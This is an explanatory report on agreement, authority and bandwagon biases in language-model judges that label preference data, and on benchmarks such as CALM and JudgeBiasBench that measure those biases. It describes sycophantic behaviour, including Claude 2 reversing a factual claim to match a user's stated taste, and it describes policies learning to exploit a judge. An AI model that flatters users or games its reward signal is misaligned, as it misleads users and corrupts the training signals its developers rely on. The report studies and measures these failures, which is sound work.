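# Agreement, authority and bandwagon biases in language-model judges that label preference data

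## How model judges came to label preference data

A preference label records that a judge rated one answer to a prompt above another. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train new models on these labels, often hundreds of thousands of them, because many of the qualities people want in an answer, such as tact or clarity, cannot be checked against an answer key. Until about 2022 the judge was nearly always a person, usually a paid crowdworker. Now it is often a model judge, a language model that a developer asks to score an answer or choose the better of two. Preference labels and rewards from a model judge are called AI feedback.

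A model trained on a judge's labels learns the judge's biases along with its standards. One bias that worries researchers is a preference for answers that agree with the user, because training on it can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts or good judgment call for a different response.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a photo caption. Answer A is a lively caption that repeats the claim. Answer B points out that nobody can see the wall from the Moon and offers a caption that leaves out the claim. A person or a model then has to choose the better answer.

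*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, describes a simple way to get a model to choose between two responses. The prompt gives the judge instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and the two candidates, and ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next word. Because model judges tend to favour an answer based on its position, the researchers ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the results. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This is called a soft label, as opposed to the hard label of 1 and 0 that a crowdworker's choice would produce.

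The labels then go into a reward model, which is a model trained on preference labels to give any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the probability of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

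Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the labels. With hard labels, training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. With the soft label above, the best fit gives A a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points.

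The formula does not record why A won. If the judge chose A for its liveliness, the reward model should learn to score lively responses higher. If the judge chose A because A agreed with the user, and chose on the same basis in thousands of other pairs, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, even on prompts the judge never labeled.

In the last stage the new model (the "policy", in the jargon of reinforcement learning) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lee and colleagues maximise

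$$(1-\beta)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

on average over the policy's answers. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, and it is there to stop the policy from finding strange text that happens to score well. They set $\beta$ to 0.05, which is a light penalty. At the exact optimum of this objective, a lead of 0.41 points would multiply the odds of A over B by $1.5^{19}$, or roughly 2,200. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, and a real score depends on much besides agreement. Still, the arithmetic explains why a 60:40 lean in the labels need not remain a 60:40 lean in the trained model.

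### Where the judge enters training

The procedure above, with a model judge supplying the labels, is the standard form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). With human labels, it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judge labels the data once, before the reinforcement learning starts, so a developer can afford a large, expensive one. However, the reward model becomes outdated as training proceeds, because it was trained on answers from an early version of the policy and the answers it has to score grow less similar to those.

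Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a reward model. Its classification loss raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward model's score with the policy's own change in log-probability.

A developer can also skip the stored labels and have the judge score answers live during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues call their version direct-RLAIF. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On a summarisation task, human raters preferred the resulting model in 60% of comparisons with a model trained using a reward model built from the labels of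 a same-size judge. Live scoring avoids staleness, but it also exposes the judge to the policy throughout training, so over many thousands of attempts the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

A live judge is often a prompted judge, a general language model that follows written instructions without extra training to turn it into a reward model. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judgment as the model's output on the material under evaluation combined with a context, which holds the prompt template and perhaps the earlier conversation. The developer's instructions go into that context, so a developer who dislikes how the judge treats agreement can add a sentence about it. The user's opinions reach the judge through the same context. An ordinary reward model takes in a conversation and an answer and returns a number. Its weights determine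 which answers it favors, and changing those priorities generally means collecting new judgments, as Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Constitutions to Control*.

### Why developers replaced people

Money was the plainest reason. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling by model cost less than a tenth as much as labelling by people. At the Chinese company Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, priced the work of ranking nine answers to one prompt at ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5 and about ¥150 for human annotators. (Their own rate of ¥6.3 a pair would put the 36 pairs nearer ¥227, which only widens the gap.)

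Speed was another reason to use model judges, and it was one of the motives for *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which started the practice. The paper aimed to train an assistant at Anthropic that would refuse harmful requests and explain its objections. Its predecessor gave canned refusals, which crowdworkers had rewarded. When the objective changes, developers can rewrite a model judge's instructions instead of collecting a new round of human labels.

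They therefore wrote 16 short principles. For each pair of answers, they drew one principle at random and used it to write a multiple-choice question asking a language model to pick the better answer. Under one principle, the model had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. They kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both sets. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

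The method had a failure related to flattery. When training ran too long, the assistant began padding its replies to hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues had the impression that rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction helped, but they report no measurement.

Because that experiment mixed human and AI labels, it could not show how the two compare. Lee and colleagues compared them directly. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to the starting model in 71% of summarisation comparisons and 63% of helpful dialogue comparisons. They preferred the RLHF model to the starting model in 73% and 64%. When the RLAIF and RLHF models were compared with each other, neither won by a significant margin. On harmlessness, 88% of the RLAIF model's responses were rated harmless, against 76% for RLHF. The similar preference rates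 are surprising because the reward models were not equally good at predicting human choices. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the reward model trained on human labels picked the answer people preferred 76.0% of the time, against 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. Two sets of labels can evidently differ on many individual pairs and still produce models that people like equally well, though people may like each model for different behaviour.

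In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) brought AI feedback to the open-source community, where preference data was scarcest. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. They then asked GPT-4 to score all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. Pairing the scored answers produced about 340,000 comparisons.

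They also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three human annotators on 400 pairs. With ties counted, chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority vote 68.6% of the time.

Developers treated agreement rates like these as grounds for automating the labelling, which was reasonable for judging general quality. But the rates are nearly useless for detecting the biases covered in this report, because they measure only how often a judge matches human annotators. If the annotators prefer agreeable answers, a judge that shares this preference will match their choices more often than one that doesn't, and so will appear more accurate.

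Consistency, the other common argument for model judges, had weaker support in these early systems. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, their largest judge picked the same position, and so a different answer, in 18% of pairs. Their smallest judge did so in 56%. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's labels were right 78% of the time on open questions but only 48% of the time on multiple-choice problems, slightly worse than chance. The judge tended to reward detail and attractive style over correctness. The model they trained on its labels won more comparisons judged by human evaluators, but the share of its responses that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by present standards, but the pattern still matters because anyone who counted only wins could mistake a more likeable but less correct model for a better one.

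### What laboratories do in 2026

The largest American AI laboratories now publish long statements of how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaces the company's earlier list of standalone principles and explains the reasons for its guidance. According to the post that introduced it, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to construct synthetic data, including "rankings of possible responses", that Anthropic can use to train future versions of Claude. The judge and the model being trained therefore belong to the same model family.

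OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's counterpart, the Model Spec, as a shared framework for training and evaluation, and lists avoiding sycophancy among its norms. OpenAI deliberately omits the training recipe from the Spec, so readers cannot tell from it which labels come from models.

Technical reports from Chinese laboratories describe their reward systems in more detail. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a system combining fixed rules, conventional reward models and "generative reward models", which are language models that produce their evaluation as text or structured output. According to the report, generative reward models are harder for the policy to exploit but noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model for tasks without checkable answers. The model compares each response with a fixed reference answer and is trained on preference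 pairs with a loss closely related to the Bradley–Terry loss. Such systems resemble both prompted judges, because they read text, and reward models, because they have learned from preference labels.

Much of the recent growth is in rubric rewards. A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a judge scores an answer, and the reward combines the scores, often as a weighted sum. Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, so that faults such as overstated certainty and sycophancy are scored and weighted separately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict what an AI agent will observe after it acts. A judge's scores on five criteria make up 90% of the reward, and rule-based checks make up the other 10% to make the reward harder to game. Judging now costs little at small scale. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on it for 50 steps of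 reinforcement learning.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which applies rubrics to research assistants that search the web, argues that concrete rubric items make the score less susceptible to the judge's biases. This is plausible for an item such as "names the year of the treaty", but less so for "responds helpfully to the user's concern", which leaves the judge as much discretion as it had without a rubric. The choice of judge still matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges in rubric training on medical and scientific questions and found that changing only the judge substantially changed the quality of the trained model.

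### The lean in human labels

The suspicion that preference labels favour agreement comes from data labelled by people. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

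*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing the human probability of preferring one answer to another with a model's probability. It remains unclear how closely the model's probability matches the human one and how its bias affects learning. There are reasons to expect any of three outcomes from the bias toward agreement.

A judge may inherit bias from the human labels used to train it. In one variant of Constitutional AI, the judge was an assistant trained on human helpfulness labels, and most capable judges today have had some training of this kind. The judge may also amplify that bias. Lee and colleagues warned that a labelling model's biases could pass into its labels and grow during reinforcement learning. When one judge labels a whole dataset, there are no other annotators whose different habits might dilute its biases.

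A model judge may avoid the bias toward answers that agree with the user. The crowdworkers who labeled Anthropic's data also wrote the user's side of the conversation, so an answer that agreed with the user agreed with the person judging it. A model judge has no opinion at stake in the conversation, and its prompt can include an instruction to disregard the user's opinion. Whether the judge follows that instruction has to be measured, and the measurement has to account for the fact that users are often right, in which case the answer that agrees with them should win.

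## What makes a judgment biased, and how the bias is measured

To find a bias toward agreement, researchers have to separate the pull of the agreement from the merit of the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, build a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench on a definition that does this. A judge $J$ receives a user's request $I$, some candidate answers $R_i$ and a context $C$, which includes the judging instructions. Ideally its verdict depends only on $Q(I,R_i)$, the quality of each answer as a response to the request:

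$$J(I, R, C) = f\big(\{Q(I,R_i)\}\big)$$

In practice the verdict may also depend on the context and on features $Z_i$ of the answers that are irrelevant to the task:

$$J(I, R, C) = f\big(\{Q(I,R_i)\}, \{Z_i\}, C\big)$$

A judge is biased if changes in $Z_i$ or $C$ systematically change its verdicts while every $Q$ stays the same. A cue is a piece of information in $Z_i$ or $C$ that accompanies an answer or the judging task without changing how good the answer is.

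A judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7 because it missed the mistake has made an error in judging quality rather than shown a bias, as no cue was involved. The distinction matters when fixing a judge, since a more capable model will make fewer such errors but may still rank a correct answer second because the other one flatters the user. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for counting errors as biases, for instance by treating a judge that overlooks faulty reasoning as biased towards fallacies.

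To apply this definition, the researcher has to decide what counts as quality. For example, a real citation that a patient can look up makes a medical answer more useful. A citation is a cue only when it doesn't affect the answer's quality.

### Where the cue sits

Agreement bias means favouring an answer because it agrees with the user's stated view, whether or not that view is right. Authority bias means favouring an answer because it carries a citation, an expert label or another sign of authority that has no bearing on the answer's quality. Bandwagon bias means favouring an answer because the judge has read that most people, or most other judges, prefer it.

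| Place | Example | Who controls it | Does an ordinary reward model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | "I'm a doctor, and I think the dose is too low" | The user | Yes |
| The answer | "You are absolutely correct", or an invented book reference | The model that wrote the answer | Yes |
| The judge's instructions | A line reporting that 90% of people prefer answer B | The developer | No |

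Where the biasing cue appears determines who can exploit the bias. A model in training writes only the answers, so it can learn to add praise or references if the judge rewards them, but it cannot edit a poll result in the judge's instructions. A developer can remove the poll result, but the user's opinion is harder to remove because the judge often needs the user's message to know what a good answer would be.

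### When deference is reasonable

The definition is hard to apply to an expert's word or a majority's opinion because these are often evidence of quality. A judge that cannot check a drug dose has good reason to defer to a pharmacist. Some tasks even require deference. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public-law exams, model judges grade essays against a reference solution and are instructed to credit departures from it only if they are legally sound.

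Bayes' rule gives the right amount of deference. Write $A$ for "answer A is better" and $B$ for "answer B is better". When someone voices an opinion, the judge should update its odds like this:

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{opinion})}{P(A \mid \text{opinion})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{opinion} \mid B)}{P(\text{opinion} \mid A)}$$

Suppose the judge is 70% sure that A is better, and a pharmacist who is right about such questions 80% of the time prefers B. The odds for B rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%, so the judge should change its verdict. If a layperson who is right 55% of the time prefers B, the probability of B should rise only from 30% to 34%, and the judge should still choose A. Now suppose the judge can look up the dose and becomes 95% sure of A. The pharmacist's opinion should then raise the probability of B from 5% to only 17%.

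The number of independent opinions behind a majority matters more than its percentage. Suppose ten people judge independently, each is right 60% of the time, and nine prefer B. Their votes multiply the odds for B by $1.5^8$, or about 26, so the judge that began at 30% for B should end at 92%. But if eight of the nine copied the ninth, the majority counts as one vote, the dissenter cancels it, and the judge should stay at 30%. A line reporting that "90% of people" prefer B omits how many people were asked and whether they judged independently.

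Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference is a fault when a model gives a claim more weight than the evidence behind it warrants. They assess this by the support available beforehand, regardless of whether the claim turns out to be true, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. By this standard, the judge that switched on the pharmacist's word was justified even if A was better. It would not have been justified in switching on the layperson's word, or in taking the pharmacist's word when it could have looked up the dose.

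If a judge cannot tell that a cited book is invented, trusting the reference may be reasonable given what it knows. This justification is weak in preference labelling, because the answer's author is usually a language model that can easily invent references. Once bad answers include references as often as good ones do, the last fraction in Bayes' rule equals 1, and a reference the judge cannot check should not affect its judgment. Deferring to a reported majority causes a separate problem when the developer plans to combine the judge's vote with the human votes, because a judge that copies the majority adds no information and the developer counts the same opinions twice.

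Shapira and colleagues also tested how sensibly models weigh sources. They added claims endorsing particular options to multiple-choice questions and had four recent models answer the questions, rather than judge other models' answers. The models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as they should. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion in only 27% of cases, against 98% for Sonnet, and half of the suggestions were correct ones offered where the model had been wrong. A test that counts only resistance to false claims would score a model that rejects suggestions indiscriminately as highly as one that rejects only false ones.

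In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate sycophancy from reasonable deference to a user's opinion. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. They use the shift caused by the third party's prediction to estimate how much weight the model gives an opinion as evidence, and count any extra shift for the user as sycophancy. The control is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it, so the third-party prompt may already produce some sycophancy.

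### CALM: add a cue and ask again

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a set of automated tests for twelve biases, including authority and bandwagon bias but not agreement with the user.

Each test starts with an ordinary judging prompt containing instructions, a question and two answers. For authority and bandwagon bias, Ye and colleagues took 150 questions per test from public datasets made for direct preference optimisation, where each question comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. After the judge gives a verdict on the original prompt, the researchers change one thing and ask again. In the bandwagon test, they add a sentence to the instructions claiming that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people believe one of the answers is better. In the authority test, they have GPT-4-Turbo invent a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person and attach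 it to an answer.

The main result is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same. If $y_i$ is the verdict on the original prompt $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the verdict with the cue, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ prompts

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't, because CALM runs its judges at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output partly random. CALM therefore gives each judge the original prompt a second time and measures the share of verdicts that stay the same, called the consistency rate. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.6% of its verdicts when the prompt was simply repeated and 84.6% when the researchers added a fake citation. This suggests that the citation's effect was closer to one percentage point than to the fifteen implied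 by the second figure alone. The comparison is rough, because CALM computes one consistency rate for the whole dataset.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, turned this subtraction into a metric called "excess", which is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate on the same prompts. They reran nine of CALM's tests on seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The typed models almost never change a verdict by chance. The median typed model had a better robustness rate than the median 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests, but a better excess in only three.

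Lukassen and colleagues also found problems in CALM's released data. The better answer always comes first, so a judge that favours the first answer looks accurate. Most of the fake citations appear to belong to other questions. To fix these problems, the researchers shuffled the answers and had GPT-4-Turbo write new citations.

Their most useful change was to put the citation on each answer in turn. CALM's own examples put it on the worse answer, which reveals bias only in judges that trust citations. A judge that distrusts every citation will look robust there, or even improve. The accuracy of the median typed model rose from 66% to 81% with the citation on the worse answer, but fell to 41% with it on the better one. The same distrust produced both results, and it would have looked like a strength if only the first placement had been tested. It is still unclear whether the distrust is a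 bias, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. A judge might treat real ones differently.

### JudgeBiasBench: put the cue on the worse answer

For each bias, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a large dataset in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. For every bias except length, they kept only pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice as long as the chosen one.

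For agreement and authority bias, Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, removing or weakening the cue in the better answer and adding it to the worse one. Its instructions were to change as little else as possible. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. The better answer corrects this, and the worse one begins "You are absolutely correct." A judge that weighs only quality should choose the better answer both before and after the rewriting.

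A rewrite can accidentally make the worse answer better. In one case, a user had written "I want to argue with you", and the rewriter was supposed to improve only the formatting of the worse reply, but it produced a useful guide to arguing well. To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs again and kept only those where it agreed with the original human label. This left 295 pairs for agreement and 380 for authority. Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the remaining pairs across seven biases and found that 95 contained the intended cue and 97 kept the original order of quality. The cue was present less often in the agreement pairs, appearing in 13 of 16.

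The filter uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is itself a model judge. If a flattering phrase misled it into disagreeing with the human label, the filter would drop the pair even if the rewrite had no flaws. The benchmark may therefore be missing some of the pairs on which the cue works best.

For the bandwagon test, Zhou and colleagues add a statement that most people prefer the worse answer. They rewrite neither answer and keep all 500 pairs without filtering, which makes the pairs harder than those in the agreement test. Before any cue was added, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the better answer in 88.5% of the agreement pairs but only 74.0% of the bandwagon pairs. Cues reverse uncertain verdicts more often than confident ones. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, they reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed models had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those given with a probability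 above 0.9. A judge could therefore score worse on the bandwagon test than on the agreement test without being more sensitive to majorities than to users.

JudgeBiasBench reports a bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct judgments that turn wrong once the cue is present. With $y_i^*$ for the correct verdict,

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i^*]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_i^*]}$$

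Zhou and colleagues prefer this to CALM's robustness rate, which does not account for whether a verdict was correct and so cannot distinguish a biased judgment from one that was already wrong.

### One judge, several scores

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and gets 80 right. The researchers then add a cue to the worse answer in every pair. The judge now gets 20 of those 80 pairs wrong and 5 of the other 20 right.

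| | Right with the cue | Wrong with the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the cue | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong without the cue | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The judge kept 60 + 15 = 75 verdicts, so its robustness rate is 75%. Its bias sensitivity rate is 20/80, or 25%. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 65%.

Robustness counts the 5 improvements and the 20 new mistakes alike, so it doesn't show whether the changes made the verdicts better or worse. Bias sensitivity leaves out the improvements. Accuracy shows the net damage but can hide changes that cancel out. If 10 verdicts had turned wrong and 10 had turned right, accuracy would have stayed at 80% even though a fifth of the verdicts changed. None of the three measures accounts for verdicts that change by chance. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have no bias, yet it would average 50% on both robustness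 and bias sensitivity. Its consistency rate would also average 50%, so its excess would be zero. If the judge in the table kept 92 verdicts on a plain repetition, its excess would be 17 points.

These differences are large in real data. Across all the JudgeBiasBench tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts turned wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts turned right. Its bias sensitivity rate was 10.2%, but its accuracy fell by only about two points. For one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 288 and 243, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so random variation cannot explain the 243 verdicts that turned right. Either the cues sometimes counted against the responses they were meant to favor, or the changes to the text altered something besides the cue.

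Skew measures the pull of a cue more directly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, only in one cue. For agreement, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" If $y_i'$ is the version with the cue, $y_i$ the version without it and $r$ the reward model's score,

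$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i') > r(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

For a prompted judge, skew is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the cue.

A skew of 50% is the right target only if the cue doesn't affect quality. Gushing praise can make an answer worse, in which case a good judge should pick the flattering version less than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare the model's skew with that of people, using the majority vote of three annotators on each pair. They also report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree, because a model and a group of annotators could each pick the flattering version half the time and still disagree about every pair. The miscalibration rate cannot reveal a bias that the judge shares with people, and neither can the agreement rates that developers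 cited when they replaced human annotators.

### When a rewrite passes for bias

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how rewriting can create the appearance of a bias. Suppose a reward model gives an answer containing typos a score of 2.0. A language model then rewrites the answer to agree with the user, but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to 2.5. The reward model appears to give half a point for agreement, but the increase may come entirely from the corrected spelling.

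Their solution is to rewrite the answer again, this time to remove the agreement, and to compare the two rewritten versions. Writing $\text{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite that adds the cue and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ for one that removes it, the estimated effect on an answer that began without the cue is

$$r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Both versions now have clean spelling and score 2.5, so the apparent bias disappears. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of real answers and then changed it back, the scores did not return to their original values, so the rewriter had evidently changed more than the sentiment.

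Rewriting twice works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this method, while Zhou and colleagues rely on their filter, which catches rewrites that reverse which response is better but not those that only narrow the gap in quality.

Agreement bias is difficult to measure with either approach. When the user is wrong, an answer that agrees with them is less accurate, so the two versions differ in quality as well as in agreement. Researchers can avoid this by adding only a phrase such as "You're absolutely right to ask", but then they are measuring the judge's preference for flattery more than its preference for answers that side with the user.

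Researchers can also keep the answers the same and change the user's message. In the Great Wall example, they could delete the user's claim about the Moon and ask the judge to compare the same two answers again, one repeating the claim and one correcting it. The relative quality of the answers still changes a little, because the correction is more useful to someone who believes the myth than to someone who never mentioned it. A good judge should therefore prefer the correction more strongly when the user has made the claim. If a judge prefers it less, the change in quality can't explain the result, and the judge is showing agreement bias.

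## Judges and the user's stated opinion

Researchers who report sycophancy in a judge may mean that it prefers answers that accept a false claim, match the user's taste, or compliment the user. A judge can have any of these preferences without the others, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the rest.

### Three kinds of agreement bias

In the earlier example, the user believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. An answer that repeats the claim or ignores it shows inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that warranted correction. Because the claim is false, an answer that corrects it is better than one that doesn't, and anyone can check that a judge that prefers the latter is mistaken.

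Suppose a user writes that free verse is lazy and asks what the assistant thinks. One answer agrees and the other defends free verse. No fact settles the matter, so the judge could prefer either answer without being wrong. But if its preference switches when the same two answers go to a user who loves free verse, the judge is rewarding answers for mirroring the user's opinion. That is not always a fault, because a user who wants help with an essay against free verse is better served by an answer that argues that side.

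A response can praise a user who has stated no claim or opinion. It can open with "What a perceptive question" whether it then corrects the user or agrees, and a judge may reward the phrase without rewarding a falsehood.

All three differ from leniency, a general lean toward accepting whatever is under review, no matter who said it. A rough formula for a judge's score keeps the four apart:

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + aF + mO + pP + c$$

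Here $q$ is the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $F$, $O$ and $P$ equal 1 if the answer respectively accepts the user's false claim, shares the user's opinion or praises the user, and 0 otherwise. The weights $a$, $m$ and $p$ are the points the judge awards for each, and $c$ is its leniency. Real judges are unlikely to combine these terms by simple addition, but the formula explains why leniency does less harm in a comparison. When the developer subtracts one answer's score from the other's, $c$ cancels, but $aF$ remains if only one answer accepts the claim. Leniency matters more when a judge marks rubric items yes or no, because a judge that marks yes too readily gives good and bad answers similar scores, and the policy has less to learn from.

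### Feedback that follows the user's taste

In an early experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants, including Claude 2 and GPT-4, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. A language model had written the 300 arguments with deliberate logical errors. The researchers then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user said they really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original and picked the more positive one. The experiment therefore measured the tone of written feedback, and no assistant gave a numerical rating.

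The assistants were often more positive about a text when the user said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. With the poems, the assistants were mirroring an opinion that facts can't settle. Much of the quality of a mathematical solution can be checked against facts, and knowing that the user likes it adds little. When the user claims to have written the text, the mirroring is mixed with flattery, because praising a text also praises its author.

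A user's stated taste can also change a model's factual claims. One argument explained that the Sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. When told that the user disliked the argument, Claude 2 replied that it "rests on a flawed premise" and denied that sunlight is a true mix of visible wavelengths. When told that the user liked it, Claude 2 called it "a strong scientific argument" and affirmed the same premise. The user had not mentioned sunlight, and the model's claims about physics apparently followed from the tone it had adopted.

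It is uncertain how far this carries over to preference labels. The assistants were talking to the user, whereas a judge reports to a developer. Also, in most preference data the user writes before the candidate answers exist, so the user cannot have liked one of them. The closest case is when a user pastes in their own poem and asks for feedback. The candidate answers might then be one kind and one frank piece of feedback, and the judge has to decide how much weight to give the user's pride in the poem.

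### Agreeable wording in the answers

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that puts each cue on the worse of two answers, defines sycophancy bias as a preference for responses that "agree with or flatter the user", regardless of truth. That definition covers all three kinds. In the accompanying example, a user states a false belief about decimals. To build the test pairs, however, Zhou and colleagues rewrote only the answers and added no opinions to the users' messages. Some of those messages will happen to contain an opinion, but many only make a request. The results are therefore best read as a test of agreeable and flattering wording, with an unknown amount of real agreement mixed in.

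| Judge | Type | Correct before the cue (%) | Correct verdicts reversed by the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 88.8 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | Prompted judge | 86.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 74.2 | 26.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | Model fine-tuned to write evaluations | 67.5 | 50.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 83.7 | 10.5 |
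| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.4 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 85.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 81.0 | 20.5 |

The last column is the bias sensitivity rate. The seven reward models in the benchmark have rates from 10.5% to 20.5%. The best of them are about as steady as the large prompted judges, despite having only 8 billion parameters. The four models fine-tuned to write evaluations did much worse, at 30% to 50%.

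The test used only 295 pairs, too few to rank Claude, which reversed about 21 of 261 verdicts (8.1%), against DeepSeek-R1, which reversed about 24 of 262 (9.2%). Auto-J lost about 100 of its 199 correct verdicts, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference between it and the other two. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Some reversals would have happened with any rewrite. The benchmark's sentiment test gives a rough estimate of how many, because it uses the same rewriting procedure but makes the worse answer sound cheerful instead of agreeable. Sixteen of the 18 judges lost a larger share of their correct verdicts to agreeable wording than to cheerful wording. The rates were 26.9% and 10.6% for Qwen3-8B, but the gap was small for Claude, at 8.1% and 5.5%. The tests use different pairs, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that agreement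 and flattery sway most judges beyond the effect of their pleasant tone.

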